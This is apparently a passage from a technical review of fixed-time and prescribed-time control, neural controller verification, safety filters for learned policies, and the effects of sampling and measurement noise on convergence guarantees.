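If these terms set the rate at which s falls, K₁ alone brings s to zero within |s(0)|/K₁ seconds. With a learned K₁, the same formula holds using the lowest value the network can output, provided that value is positive and larger than any disturbance.

Mirzaee and Kazemi don't derive this bound. Their theorem states that the error vanishes "within a specified time frame", but the proof concludes only asymptotic stability, treats the gains as constants and assumes an exact model. The inequality for s also doesn't follow from the equations as written, because the switching term is part of the action u, whereas s′ depends on the rate of change of u. On the surface, the force error e should follow e′ = −α₁e − α₂ sgn(e)|e|^γ, which brings e to zero in finite time only for γ below 1, but they allow any γ between 0 and 2.

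The simulations compare four controllers under two sets of starting states and external forces. The error below is squared and weighted by time, so later errors count more. The effort is the total of the squared torques.

| Controller | Error, test 1 | Error, test 2 | Effort, test 1 | Effort, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding mode | 4.49 | 34.97 | 328,947 | 355,072 |
| Terminal sliding mode, fixed gains | 3.33 | 24.98 | 11,888 | 18,014 |
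| Adaptive passivity-based control | 0.82 | 6.25 | 9,324 | 16,452 |
| Terminal sliding mode, learned gains | 0.23 | 1.41 | 6,064 | 13,462 |

Learned gains reduced the time-weighted error by a factor of 14 in the first test and 18 in the second, with less control effort. A low time-weighted error suggests fast settling but doesn't give a settling time.

### Filtering the learned action

A filter doesn't need to know how wrong the policy is. At each instant it checks whether the learned action u_L makes a Lyapunov function V fall fast enough, and if not, it finds the closest action that does. For a system of the form x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, V′ equals A(x) + B(x)u. Write φ for the required speed, α₁V^(1+1/μ) + α₂V^(1−1/μ) with μ > 1. If u_L falls short, the closest sufficient action is

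u = u_L − (A + Bu_L + φ)Bᵀ/|B|².

With actuator limits there is usually no such formula, but the problem is still a quadratic programme, meaning it minimises a quadratic function subject to linear constraints. Computers can solve small quadratic programmes fast enough to solve one at every control step.

The constraints may conflict, however. If the strongest allowed action can't make V fall at the speed φ, the programme has no solution. The usual remedy is a slack variable δ, which relaxes the condition at a price. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives such a programme for exponential convergence. It stays close to a reference action, which could come from a learned policy, and adds a penalty on δ². Garg, Arabi and Panagou (2019), in *Fixed-time control under spatiotemporal and input constraints*, use a fixed-time condition, though they minimise the control effort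 instead of the distance from a reference action. Combining the two gives a fixed-time filter:

minimise |u − u_L|² + Mδ²
subject to V′ ≤ −φ + δV, u within its limits, and δ ≥ 0.

This programme always has a solution away from the target, because V is positive there and a large enough δ makes any allowed action feasible. But a large enough δ also permits V to rise, so having a solution doesn't guarantee convergence.

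### What the slack does to the deadline

Garg and Panagou (2020), in *Characterization of Domain of Fixed-time Stability under Control Input Constraints*, work out how much slack the guarantee can tolerate. Dividing the relaxed condition by V gives

V′/V ≤ −(α₁V^(1/μ) + α₂V^(−1/μ)) + δ.

The expression in brackets is never less than 2√(α₁α₂), so V always falls if δ stays below that value. For a deadline T_c they set α₁ = α₂ = μπ/(2T_c). With ρ = δ/(2α₁), calculated from the largest slack that occurs, their time bound for ρ between 0 and 1 can be written as

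T ≤ T_c · (1 + (2/π) arcsin ρ)/√(1 − ρ²).

With no slack (ρ = 0), the bound on settling time is T_c. The bound rises to 1.54 times T_c at ρ = 0.5, 3.9 times at 0.9, and 13.5 times at 0.99. If ρ is 1 or more, the guarantee covers only starting states where V^(1/μ) is below ρ − √(ρ² − 1).

For example, let x′ = x + u with |u| ≤ 2, V = x², μ = 2 and a deadline of 1 second. Suppose the learned action is always zero and the penalty on slack is so high that the filter uses slack only when full force isn't enough.

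| Start | Largest ρ | Guaranteed time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0 | 1 s | 0.18 s |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 s | 0.72 s |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 8.8 s | 1.4 s |
| 1.8 | 1.14 | none | 2.3 s |
| 2.1 | grows without limit | none | never |

If the system starts at 2.1, its state diverges to infinity even though the programme has a solution at every instant. It does converge from 1.8, but the formula covers only starts within 0.59. The guarantee is loose because it applies the worst value to the whole trajectory, as a neural certificate with a single κ does.

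Garg and Panagou tested how the slack depends on the input limit and the deadline in a two-variable system that tends to leave the target region, a disc of radius 1. The largest slack fell as they raised the limit from 16 to 25 and as they extended the deadline from 1 second to 10. By their equations, with a limit of 16 and a deadline of 1 second, the slack δ must be at least 1.06 at the starting point, and no slack is needed there once the limit reaches about 16.5. However, they tested only one starting state, and the theorem needs the largest slack over all starting states.

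Unlike the objective of the filter above, theirs lets δ be negative and rewards negative values, so the programme uses extra force to converge before the deadline. Around a learned policy, this would override actions that already satisfy the fixed-time condition.

### Good actions that the filter rejects

The fixed-time condition can also rule out actions that would bring the system to its goal on time. Garg, Arabi and Panagou simulate a car that should reach 22 m/s within 10 seconds while keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. V is the squared speed error, μ is 5, and the car can accelerate or brake at up to 0.25 g (2.45 m/s²). The starting speeds range from 17 to 27 m/s.

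A car that starts 5 m/s too fast could brake at a steady 1 m/s² and reach its target speed in 5 seconds, half the 10-second deadline. But the condition requires 4.8 m/s² at the first instant, almost twice what the brakes can deliver. The filter would therefore override this gentle policy immediately, apply the brakes fully and still need slack. With drag ignored, ρ is 0.59 at the start, which extends the guaranteed time from 10 seconds to 17. The filter stops interfering only when the speed error is below about 1.3 m/s, where the policy's own braking satisfies the condition. The filtered car reaches its target speed in about 3.1 seconds, but it brakes much harder than it needed to meet the deadline.

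In the simulations, the car reached the desired speed when it had enough room and slowed down when it came too close to the car ahead. The safety condition takes priority over the speed target, so the car may miss the deadline for reaching that speed if traffic is in the way.

Roy Chowdhury and Sarangan (2026), in *Fixed-Time Voltage Regulation in Distribution Networks with Impedance Awareness*, apply the same kind of programme to a simulated power network with 33 nodes, again without a learned controller. After a disturbance, the voltage at one node returned to within 5 percent of its nominal value in 6.4 to 7.3 seconds, depending on the exponents. An exponential version took 17.8 seconds and a robust predictive controller took 36.6. The fixed-time results are below the theoretical bounds in their table, 7.7 to 8.9 seconds, but these bounds don't seem to follow from their formula. For exponents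 of 1.9 and 0.1 and the stated gains of 10, the formula gives about 0.17 seconds, but the table lists 8.93. If both times are in the same units, the simulated recovery of 7.27 seconds was about 40 times the proved bound. The limits on reactive power could explain this delay, because the formula assumes that the controller never needs slack.

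## Can arrival in a small target region by a deadline be proved instead?

A fixed-time condition sets how fast V must fall at every instant, so it ruled out gentle braking that would have met the deadline. Many users only need to know that, from every starting state in a set X₀, the system enters a target region G by time T and avoids certain unsafe states on the way. Control theorists call this a reach-avoid property, and the gently braking car has it.

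A system controlled by an ordinary Lipschitz network can also reach the target region G by a deadline, because G has positive size and the state doesn't have to reach a single point exactly.

### Enclosing every trajectory

Reachability analysis follows all trajectories at once by computing with sets of states. Suppose that the network updates its action every h seconds and that the action stays constant in between. Beginning with R₀ = X₀, the algorithm repeats three steps for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

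1. Find a set that contains every action the network can output for a state in R_k.
2. Find a set that contains every state the system can pass through in the next h seconds under those actions. If this set overlaps the unsafe states, the proof fails.
3. Find a set R_(k+1) that contains every possible state at the end of the period. If it lies inside G, stop.

If the algorithm stops after n periods, every trajectory from X₀ is inside G at time nh. The method requires a model of the system but no Lyapunov function. Its stopping condition is slightly stricter than the claim requires, because all the trajectories have to be in G at the same moment. If some pass through early and others late, dividing X₀ into smaller boxes and treating each one separately helps.

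Each set may be larger than necessary, and the excess can grow from one period to the next. For example, the system x(next) = 1.05x + 0.05u with u = −11x halves its state at every step. A calculation that keeps only separate ranges for x and u ignores the fact that a larger x comes with a more negative u, so its enclosure becomes 1.05 + 0.55 = 1.6 times as wide at every step. If x starts between 0.04 and 0.05, the enclosure is 0.105 wide after five steps, while the true set is 0.0003 wide.

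The remedy is to bound the network's output by functions of the state. If the verifier can show that u is within e of −11x, the two terms in x partly cancel, and a width w becomes 0.5w + 0.1e. The width then settles at 0.2e instead of growing.

The shape of the enclosures also matters. Suppose the state circles the target at a constant distance and the algorithm encloses each set in an upright box. Turning a square by 45 degrees makes the box around it √2 times as wide. After eight turns, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. With one-degree steps, a full circle makes the box about 480 times as wide, so shorter steps can make the result worse. Modern tools therefore use more flexible shapes, such as Taylor models, which describe a set by a polynomial plus a small error range.

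### What current tools can prove

Developers of these tools compare them every year on neural network controllers. In the July 2026 round, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach extends the α,β-CROWN verifier that several neural Lyapunov methods use. The table gives the run times of three tools on the benchmarks in which the system has to arrive somewhere:

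| System | State variables | Claim | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring, sigmoid network | 4 | reaches target within 5 s | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.15 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | reaches target within 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | in goal at 6 s, no collision | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | in goal at 6 s, no collision | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
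| Quadrotor | 12 | altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 by 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | not proved |
| Cart and pole | 4 | within 0.001 of the target from 8 s to 10 s | 227 s, smaller X₀ | not proved | not proved |

Reachability analysis can handle twelve state variables, far more than the neural Lyapunov verifiers could, because it only has to cover the states that the system visits from X₀, whereas a Lyapunov certificate has to cover a whole region.

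The number of control steps can matter more than the number of variables. The quadrotor's network acts 50 times in 5 seconds, while the cart-pole controller acts 500 times in 10 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the enclosures too loose for most tools. CORA succeeded only with X₀ shrunk to 40 percent of its width along each of the four axes, or 2.6 percent of its volume.

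Dividing X₀ into boxes keeps the enclosures tight but takes more computation. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach proved the claim only from a starting set with ranges a hundredth as wide.

The starting sets are small even when a proof succeeds. The unicycle's starting set spans 0.05 units in each position coordinate, 0.01 radians of heading and 0.01 units of speed. Covering a range of 1 in each of the four variables would take four million such sets. JuliaReach takes 7.1 seconds per set, so checking them all would take about eleven months on one machine, even if the controller works from all those states.

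The training method can make the proofs much easier. The two robot networks are the same size, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single states, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster. All the benchmark networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

Disproving a claim takes less work, since one trajectory that violates it is enough. For a model aeroplane with 12 state variables, each of the three tools took less than seven seconds to find a trajectory that leaves the safe set. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as acting continuously, which can change the result. For a network that acts every 0.05 seconds, the other three tools proved that a pendulum is within its permitted angles from 0.5 to 1 second. With continuous action, immrax found a trajectory that reaches those angles too late.

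### A bound on the expected arrival time

An enclosure has to cover the worst sequence of disturbances, however improbable. If the disturbances are random with a known distribution, a bound on the average may be more useful. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, obtain one from a ranking supermartingale. This is a function V that is never negative and satisfies

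expected V(next state) ≤ V(current state) − ε, with ε > 0,

at every state outside the target. Computer scientists first used such functions to prove that programs with random choices terminate.

The time bound follows in two lines. Up to the moment of arrival, each step lowers the expected value of V by at least ε, so after any number of steps the total expected decrease is at least ε times the expected number of steps taken outside the target. The total decrease can't exceed V(0), the value at the start, because V is never negative. If N is the number of steps until arrival, then

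expected N ≤ V(0)/ε.

For V(0) = 10 and ε = 0.1, the expected arrival time is at most 100 steps, or 5 seconds at 0.05 seconds per step. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound on the chance of being late:

P(N ≥ t) ≤ V(0)/(εt).

This bound falls slowly as the deadline grows. In the example, the deadline has to be 10,000 steps, or more than eight minutes, to bring the bound on the chance of lateness down to 1 percent.

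If V can't change by more than c in one step, Azuma's inequality gives a much better bound:

P(N ≥ t) ≤ exp(εV(0)/(c+ε)²) · exp(−ε²t/(2(c+ε)²)).

With c = 0.5, a deadline of 532 steps (27 seconds) is now enough to keep the chance of missing it to at most 1 percent. Lechner and colleagues define c as the largest change in the state, but the inequality needs the largest change in V. The first can replace the second only if V changes no faster than the state does. Otherwise, multiplying V and ε by a large number would make the probability bound decay faster without changing the system or the expected-time bound.

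To verify V, their algorithm checks a stricter condition at each point of a grid over the state space. The expected decrease in V must exceed τK, where τ is the grid spacing and K depends on the Lipschitz constants of the system, the policy and V. This margin ensures that the original condition also holds between grid points. To bound the expected value of V, which is a neural network, the algorithm divides the range of the disturbance into cells and bounds V on each. Subtracting τK from the smallest expected decrease on the grid gives a valid ε.

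The experiments used policies trained with PPO for two systems, one of them an inverted pendulum, each with two state variables and random noise. The algorithm found and verified a V in 176 seconds for the pendulum and 559 seconds for the other. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method is limited to small systems.

The bound V(0)/ε on expected arrival time is exact if V(x) is the true expected arrival time from x, because V then falls by exactly 1 per step on average. A trained V need not fall evenly, so the bound can be loose. The state where V falls most slowly sets ε for the whole region, as with the single rate κ in a neural Lyapunov certificate.

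### Adding unsafe states

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) extends the certificate to cover unsafe states. For a required probability p below 1, V must be at most 1 on the starting set and at least 1/(1−p) on the unsafe set. V must also fall by at least ε per step on average wherever it is at most 1/(1−p) outside the target. If p = 0.9, for example, V would have to rise at least tenfold for the system to reach an unsafe state, even though it tends to fall. A standard inequality for such processes limits the probability of that rise to 1 − p, so the system reaches the target safely with probability at least p.

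Their theorem has no deadline, but the same conditions imply one. Stop the process when the state reaches the target, when V reaches 1/(1−p), or after t steps. V starts at no more than 1 and loses ε per step on average, so

P(V reaches 1/(1−p)) / (1−p) + εt · P(still under way after t steps) ≤ 1.

If t is at least 1/(ε(1−p)), the two kinds of failure together have a probability of at most 1 − p, so the system arrives safely within 1/(ε(1−p)) steps with probability at least p. For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this deadline is 1,000 steps.

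In experiments with a 3-hour time limit, the method proved safe arrival with a probability of 93.3 percent for a two-variable system, 92.1 percent for a pendulum and 90.4 percent for a robot that has to avoid two obstacles. A simpler method, which first looks for a ranking supermartingale and considers the unsafe states only afterwards, proved 83.4 percent for the two-variable system and 47.9 percent for the pendulum, and failed on the robot.

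Žikelić and colleagues also tested three policies trained for 20 rounds of PPO instead of 100, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. None passed verification unchanged. When the algorithm could adjust the policy together with V, it repaired two of them, with proved probabilities of 96.7 and 80.9 percent, but could not repair the pendulum policy.

Proving a higher probability requires a steeper V. At p = 0.999999, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting set and the unsafe set, which gives it a huge Lipschitz constant and requires a very fine grid. If the network represents the logarithm of V instead, its output only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) combined logarithmic certificates with tighter Lipschitz bounds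 to verify reach-avoid properties with probabilities as high as 99.9999 percent. The deadline formula is of little help at that level, because with ε = 0.01 it allows 100 million steps, or 58 days at 0.05 seconds per step.

### The best achievable time

The proofs so far concern a given policy. Hamilton-Jacobi theory gives the shortest time that any policy could achieve. The minimum time-to-reach function φ(x) is zero in the target region, and elsewhere it satisfies

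min over u of ∇φ(x)·x′ = −1,

where x′ is the system's motion under the action u. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation with a running cost of 1 per second, so the lowest total cost is the shortest time.

The frictionless cart with unit mass and a force of at most 1 needs at least 2√d seconds to move from rest at distance d to rest at the origin. From distance 4 it needs at least 4 seconds, so no policy can meet a 3-second deadline, however it is trained.

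Solving the equation on a grid becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 points per variable, six variables require a trillion points. Researchers therefore train networks to satisfy the equation approximately, which raises the question of how far the learned function is from the true one.

A common formulation fixes a time horizon T. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the target region, with negative values inside it. The value of x is the lowest l that the best policy can reach within T. The state can reach the target in time exactly when its value is zero or less, and φ(x) is the shortest horizon for which this holds. If a learned value function matches l at the end of the horizon and violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for the value by at most ε everywhere, its error over the whole horizon is at most εT. For ε = 0.01 and T = 5 seconds, a learned value below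 −0.05 therefore proves that the state can reach the target in time. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) derives formal error bounds of this kind for learned reachable sets, and *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) also combines learned value functions with formal verification.

For systems with random disturbances, *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) defines the value as the highest probability of reaching the target within the remaining time without first entering the unsafe set. This definition includes the deadline, so it doesn't have to be derived from ε afterwards.

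A value function proves that some policy can arrive in time, but not that a particular network does. For a given network, one can drop the minimum over u and look for a nonnegative function W that satisfies W′ ≤ −1 + η outside the target, throughout a region that the state can't leave before it arrives. The system then arrives within W(x)/(1 − η) seconds, even if W isn't close to φ. An error of η = 0.1 in the rate makes the proved time 11 percent longer.

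### After the deadline

A correct proof that a system enters the target by T doesn't show that it stays there. For the cart on a spring in the ARCH competition, the target region consists of positions from −0.1 to 0.2 and velocities from −0.9 to −0.6. While the cart is in this region, its position falls by at least 0.6 per second. The region spans only 0.3 in position, so the cart must leave within half a second of arriving.

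For a deterministic system, running the reachability analysis a little longer can sometimes prove that the state stays in G. If a later enclosure R_m lies inside an earlier one R_k, the enclosures from R_k to R_m also cover all motion from step m onwards. If all of these lie inside G, including the motion between steps, the state never leaves G. This works only if the controller shrinks the sets faster than the calculation inflates them.

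With random disturbances, a controller may be unable to guarantee that the state stays in the target. Lechner and colleagues assume that the system can't leave the target after entering it. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) removes this assumption by requiring V to keep falling on average in the outer part of the target, wherever V ≥ M. Outside the target, V must be at least M + s + δ, where s is the most that V can rise in one step and δ > 0.

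A state that leaves the inner region {V ≤ M} then has V at no more than M + s, and V has to rise by at least another δ, against its tendency, before the state is outside the target. The probability that this ever happens is at most

p = (M + s)/(M + s + δ).

If the state does leave the target, it returns to the inner region with probability 1 and the same argument applies again. The probability of N exits is at most p^N, so the state eventually stays in the target permanently. The expected number of exits is at most p + p² + … = (M + s)/δ. With M = 1 and s = δ = 0.5, this bound is three. Since each return takes a limited number of steps on average, the certificate also bounds the expected total time outside the target.

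The method produced certificates for a two-variable system in 61 minutes and for a pendulum in 44. The targets in these tests were easy to reach because they covered the whole state space except for two small rectangles near its edge, which make up 3 percent of the space for the first system and less than 2 percent for the pendulum. The learned certificates do identify smaller sets where the systems settle.

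### Joining a proof of arrival to a local proof

For a deterministic system, a local stability proof can extend a proof of arrival. The arrival proof shows that every trajectory enters a small region around the target by time T, and the stability proof shows that the state converges exponentially to the target from anywhere in that region. Together they bound the time needed to come within any given tolerance of the target, even if the network behaves too irregularly far from the target for a single Lyapunov certificate to cover all starting states.

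*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) gives such a proof for networks that imitate model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller computes the sequence of actions over the next few steps that minimizes an objective while respecting all limits, applies the first action, then repeats from the new state. This can take too long for a fast system. A trained ReLU network computes an action almost at once, but it must imitate the MPC controller closely enough for the guarantee to hold.

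Let e(x) be the difference between the network's action and the MPC action. For a linear system that MPC stabilises exponentially, they prove two results:

- If the largest error is small enough, the state converges exponentially to a neighbourhood of the target.
- If the error also changes slowly enough with x near the target, meaning that it has a small Lipschitz constant there, the state converges exponentially to the target itself.

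If the neighbourhood in the first result lies inside the region covered by the second, the state converges to the target from the whole starting region. The second result requires the network's action at the target to be exactly right, because a constant error has a Lipschitz constant of zero. One can subtract any remaining offset after training, as Quartz and colleagues do.

The number of steps is easy to work out in one variable. Take the earlier system x(next) = 1.2x + u, where the policy u = −0.482x shrinks the state to 71.8 percent of its size at each step. If a network imitates this policy with an error of at most 0.01 everywhere and at most 0.1|x| when |x| is below 0.05, then

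|x(n)| ≤ 0.718^n |x(0)| + 0.0355(1 − 0.718^n).

Starting from x = 1, the state comes within 0.05 of zero after at most 13 steps. The second limit then applies, so each step shrinks the state to at most 81.8 percent of its previous size. The state comes within 0.0001 of zero after at most 31 more steps, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 11 or 12 steps.

Both the largest error and its Lipschitz constant come from mixed-integer linear programming, which is linear optimisation with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU unit fits into such a programme because it is either on or off, so a single 0-or-1 variable describes its state. The results are exact, unlike the grid-based bounds on stochastic certificates, but the number of on-off combinations doubles with every unit. Fabiani and Goulart also point out that, in the first result, a proof that tolerates a larger error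 guarantees only a slower approach to the neighbourhood.

Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and some of the networks that failed the second condition still behaved well. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) check stability more directly, using a quadratic programme instead of the linear ones. Their method accepts more networks but takes longer to solve. They tested it on controllers for a power converter.

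The first stage can still work if the system's parameters are uncertain. In a second paper, *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, Fabiani and Goulart (2022) start from a controller under which a function Ψ shrinks to at most λΨ at every step, whatever values the parameters take within known limits. The network's error adds at most d to Ψ per step. With λ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, a state that starts with Ψ = 1 has Ψ ≤ 0.2 after at most 21 steps. Ψ then stays at or below 0.2, because 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.19. This doesn't prove that the state gets any closer to the target than Ψ = 0.1.

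## Do the time bounds survive sampling, noise and actuator limits?

The reachability proofs in the previous section accounted for the sampling period, and such proofs can also include actuator limits and bounded disturbances. Most proofs of finite-time and fixed-time convergence instead assume that the controller measures the state exactly, reacts continuously and can apply any action it computes.

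### Sampling

If a digital controller holds each action for h seconds, the square-root law u = −sgn(x)|x|^(1/2) for x′ = u gives

x(next) = x − h·sgn(x)|x|^(1/2).

The explicit Euler method, the simplest way to solve the differential equation numerically, uses the same formula. Far from the target, the sampled system moves almost exactly like the continuous one. Close to it, the held action carries the state past zero. A state at a jumps to −a and back again if 2a = h√a, which means

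a = h²/4.

Once |x| is below h², the next state is at most h²/4 from zero. After that, the distance grows towards h²/4 unless the state lands exactly on zero. Sampling therefore replaces exact arrival at zero with practical convergence to within h²/4, which is 0.000025 at 100 samples per second.

With a gain k in front of the square root, the amplitude is (hk/2)², so doubling the law's speed quadruples the amplitude of the final oscillation. Bingöl simulated several laws tuned to guarantee arrival from x = 1 within 1 second. With h = 0.031, the finite-time law oscillated with an amplitude of 0.00096 and the fixed-time law with 0.0039, both close to the predicted values.

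Fixed-time laws have a worse problem far from the target. In continuous time, the combined law x′ = −sgn(x)|x|^(1/2) − x³ reaches the target within 2.5 seconds from any start. With h = 0.01, it diverges from any start beyond about 14.1. A state that starts at 15, for example, goes to −18.8, then 47.6, then −1,030. A smaller h moves this limit outwards, to roughly √(2/h), but no h makes the sampled law fixed-time stable over all states.

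### Chattering and better discretisation

For the discontinuous law u = −sgn(x), sampling makes the action jump between −1 and 1 forever. *Analysis of explicit and implicit discrete-time equivalent-control based sliding mode controllers* (2013) shows this chattering in simulations even after the disturbance has vanished and the switching is no longer useful.

The implicit Euler method avoids it by computing the action from the next state instead of the present one:

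x(next) = x − h·s, with s = sgn(x(next)),

where s may be anything between −1 and 1 if x(next) is zero. If |x| is above h, the solution is s = sgn(x), as before. If |x| is at most h, the solution is s = x/h, which brings the state exactly to zero, and the action then stays at zero. Suppose a disturbance d smaller than 1 also acts on the system. The state then stays within h|d| of zero, and the action cancels the disturbance one sample late. *Implicit Euler numerical simulations of sliding mode systems* (2009) proves finite-time convergence without chattering for a class of sliding mode systems, and notes that it doesn't require a high sampling rate. Research on the method continues, for instance in *Implicit discretization of PID-like sliding-mode control with third-order output accuracy* (2026).

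The implicit method doesn't preserve exact arrival for every law, however. For the square-root law, each new state near zero is about (x/h)², which shrinks extremely fast but never reaches zero. A consistent discretisation, meaning one that keeps the type of convergence, is easy to find here because the continuous solution is known: √|x| falls by h/2 in every period. The held action that reproduces this is

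u = −sgn(x)(|x|^(1/2) − h/4) if |x| > h²/4, and u = −x/h otherwise.

With h = 0.1 and a start at 0.02, the three versions give:

| Step | Explicit | Implicit | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00586 | 0.01000 | 0.00836 |
| 2 | −0.00180 | 0.00382 | 0.00172 |
| 3 | 0.00244 | 0.00087 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.00250 | 0.00006 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.00250 | 0.0000004 | 0 |

*Consistent Discretization of a Class of Predefined-Time Stable Systems* (2020) does the same for a family of predefined-time laws. Its discretisation is exact without disturbances and keeps predefined-time stability with them, even at large step sizes where explicit Euler oscillates unstably. Preserving the property is harder with several state variables. *Consistent discretization of finite/fixed-time controllers* (2022) treats homogeneous controllers and proves that its discretisation preserves stability at least locally. The property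 holds globally only if, roughly, a scaled measure of distance from the target is a Lyapunov function for the sampled system.

These methods also need an accurate model. Close to zero, the action −x/h is a deadbeat controller, so again the state reaches exactly zero only if the actuator's strength exactly matches the model.

Sampling affects prescribed-time control differently, because the gain k/(T_p − t) grows as t approaches the deadline T_p. At each step, the sampled law multiplies the state by 1 − hk/(T_p − t), which no longer shrinks the state during the last hk/2 seconds before the deadline. Bingöl therefore caps the gain at 0.8/h. With h = 0.107 and an initial state of 1, the cap reduced the largest error after the deadline from 0.005 to 0.00003.

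Sampling faster and faster as the deadline approaches does not by itself preserve the continuous-time tolerance for errors in actuator strength. Let each period be a fraction q of the remaining time, so that every step multiplies the state by 1 − qk. If the actuator is b times as strong as the designer thinks, the continuous-time state still reaches zero at T_p for any positive b. With sampling, the factor becomes 1 − qbk, so b has to be below 2/(qk), which is 10 for q = 0.1 and k = 2. *Implementing prescribed-time convergent control* (2022) proves more generally that even infinitely frequent sampling near the deadline can't tolerate the extreme uncertainty that the continuous-time theorems allow, unless the designer matches the sampling to the growth of the control action.

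### Noise near a deadline

A controller acts on the measurement x + n, where n is the sensor's error, so under prescribed-time control the action contains the term −kn/(T_p − t). With k = 2 and an error of 0.001, the magnitude of this term is 0.2 at 0.01 seconds before the deadline and 20 at 0.0001 seconds before it. With one state variable, this growth affects only the action. The controller always pushes x towards −n, so the state ends up no farther from zero than the largest measurement error.

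When the system has both position and velocity, the state can diverge as well. In *On inherent limitations in robustness and performance*, Aldana-López, Seeber and colleagues (2022) study chains of two or more integrators, such as the frictionless cart, under controllers that force arrival at one fixed instant regardless of when the motion starts. They prove that for any limit on the noise, however small, some noise signal within that limit makes the state grow without bound as the deadline approaches. This happens because the speed needed to cover a given measured distance rises as the remaining time shrinks. If the measured position is 1 millimetre from the target 1 millisecond before the deadline, the controller has to move the cart at an average of 1 metre per second to arrive on time.

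Their example is the cart with

u = −6x₁/(1 − t)² − 4x₂/(1 − t),

which arrives at t = 1 without noise. They add a position error of 0.1√(1 − t), which itself fades to zero at the deadline. The velocity nevertheless contains the term 0.08/√(1 − t), which is 0.8 a hundredth of a second before the deadline and 8 a ten-thousandth of a second before it. Any error between 90 and 100 percent of this curve also makes the velocity diverge. Ordinary sensor noise has no reason to follow such a curve, so the theorem describes the worst case and not typical behaviour.

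The same limitation applies to observers, which estimate unmeasured states such as velocity. Suppose the error in a position measurement stays at −1 millimetre, then rises steadily to +1 millimetre during the last 2 milliseconds before the deadline. An observer that would recover the exact velocity at the deadline from noise-free measurements can't distinguish this rise from real motion, so its estimate is wrong by 1 metre per second.

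*Stabilization for a perturbed chain of integrators in prescribed time* (2019) had raised a similar objection. It argued that the feedback laws it studied allow no bound on the state in terms of the size of the noise, and judged them ill-suited to noisy measurements.

### The usual fixes and the replies

*Prescribed-Time Control and Its Latest Developments*, a survey by researchers who develop these methods, also identifies measurement noise as the major concern. It recommends either giving the controller a deadline slightly later than the real one or capping the gain, with some loss of precision.

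Both fixes prevent the divergence, but the state no longer reaches the target exactly. If the law with k = 2 and T_p = 1 stops 0.01 seconds early, the state ends 0.0001 from the target after a start at 1 but 0.1 from it after a start at 1,000, so the accuracy at the deadline again depends on the starting point. Another fix switches the controller off once the state is within a chosen distance of the target. Aldana-López and colleagues point out that a trajectory from far away gets that close only just before the deadline, when the gain is already very large, and that noise may keep it from getting that close at all.

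Abdel Aal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Prescribed-Time Regulation*, calculate the error that remains when the same cart controller is capped. If its gains stop growing 0.2 seconds before a 1-second deadline, the state at the deadline is between 0.02 and 14 percent of its initial size, depending on the initial mix of position and velocity. They also use the lower bound for time-varying Lipschitz constants, which applies to any capped design, to show that each tenfold improvement in accuracy requires the accumulated gain to increase by at least 2.3.

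Several papers defend prescribed-time control, but mostly against objections other than measurement noise. *Prescribed-Time Stability Properties of Interconnected Systems* (2024) emphasises that the control input stays bounded although the gains go to infinity, but its argument doesn't cover measurement noise. *Prescribed-Time Observer Is Naturally Robust Against Disturbances and Uncertainties* (2025) aims to prove that an observer can completely reject bounded disturbances of any size. The growing gain does make this possible, but these disturbances act on the system rather than the sensor, so the result doesn't cover measurement noise either.

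*Prescribed-time Control for Linear Systems in Canonical Form Via Nonlinear Feedback* (2022) addresses noise with a controller whose largest gain grows like 1/(T_p − t)^n for a system with n state variables, compared with 1/(T_p − t)^(2n) in an earlier output-feedback design. In a simulation of the cart with noisy position measurements, the controller maintained its performance, with slight chattering near the deadline. This is encouraging, but the simulation tested only one noise signal, so it doesn't contradict a theorem about worst-case noise.

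According to the same paper, unbounded gain appears in every strict finite-time, fixed-time or prescribed-time result. The square-root law has an infinite slope at zero, but the noise in its action stays limited. An error of 0.0001 produces an action of about 0.01, a hundred times the error, but a smaller error produces a smaller action at any time. Under prescribed-time control, the same error produces an ever larger action as the deadline approaches.

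Some newer designs aim only to bring the state into a small neighbourhood of the target by the deadline. *Practical prescribed-time prescribed performance control with asymptotic convergence* (2026) does this with a gain that reaches a finite value at the deadline, after which the state converges asymptotically.

### Actuator limits

If x′ = u and |u| ≤ 1, the state moves by at most 1 unit per second. Reaching the origin from x(0) therefore takes at least |x(0)| seconds, so no controller can guarantee a single time bound for all starting states.

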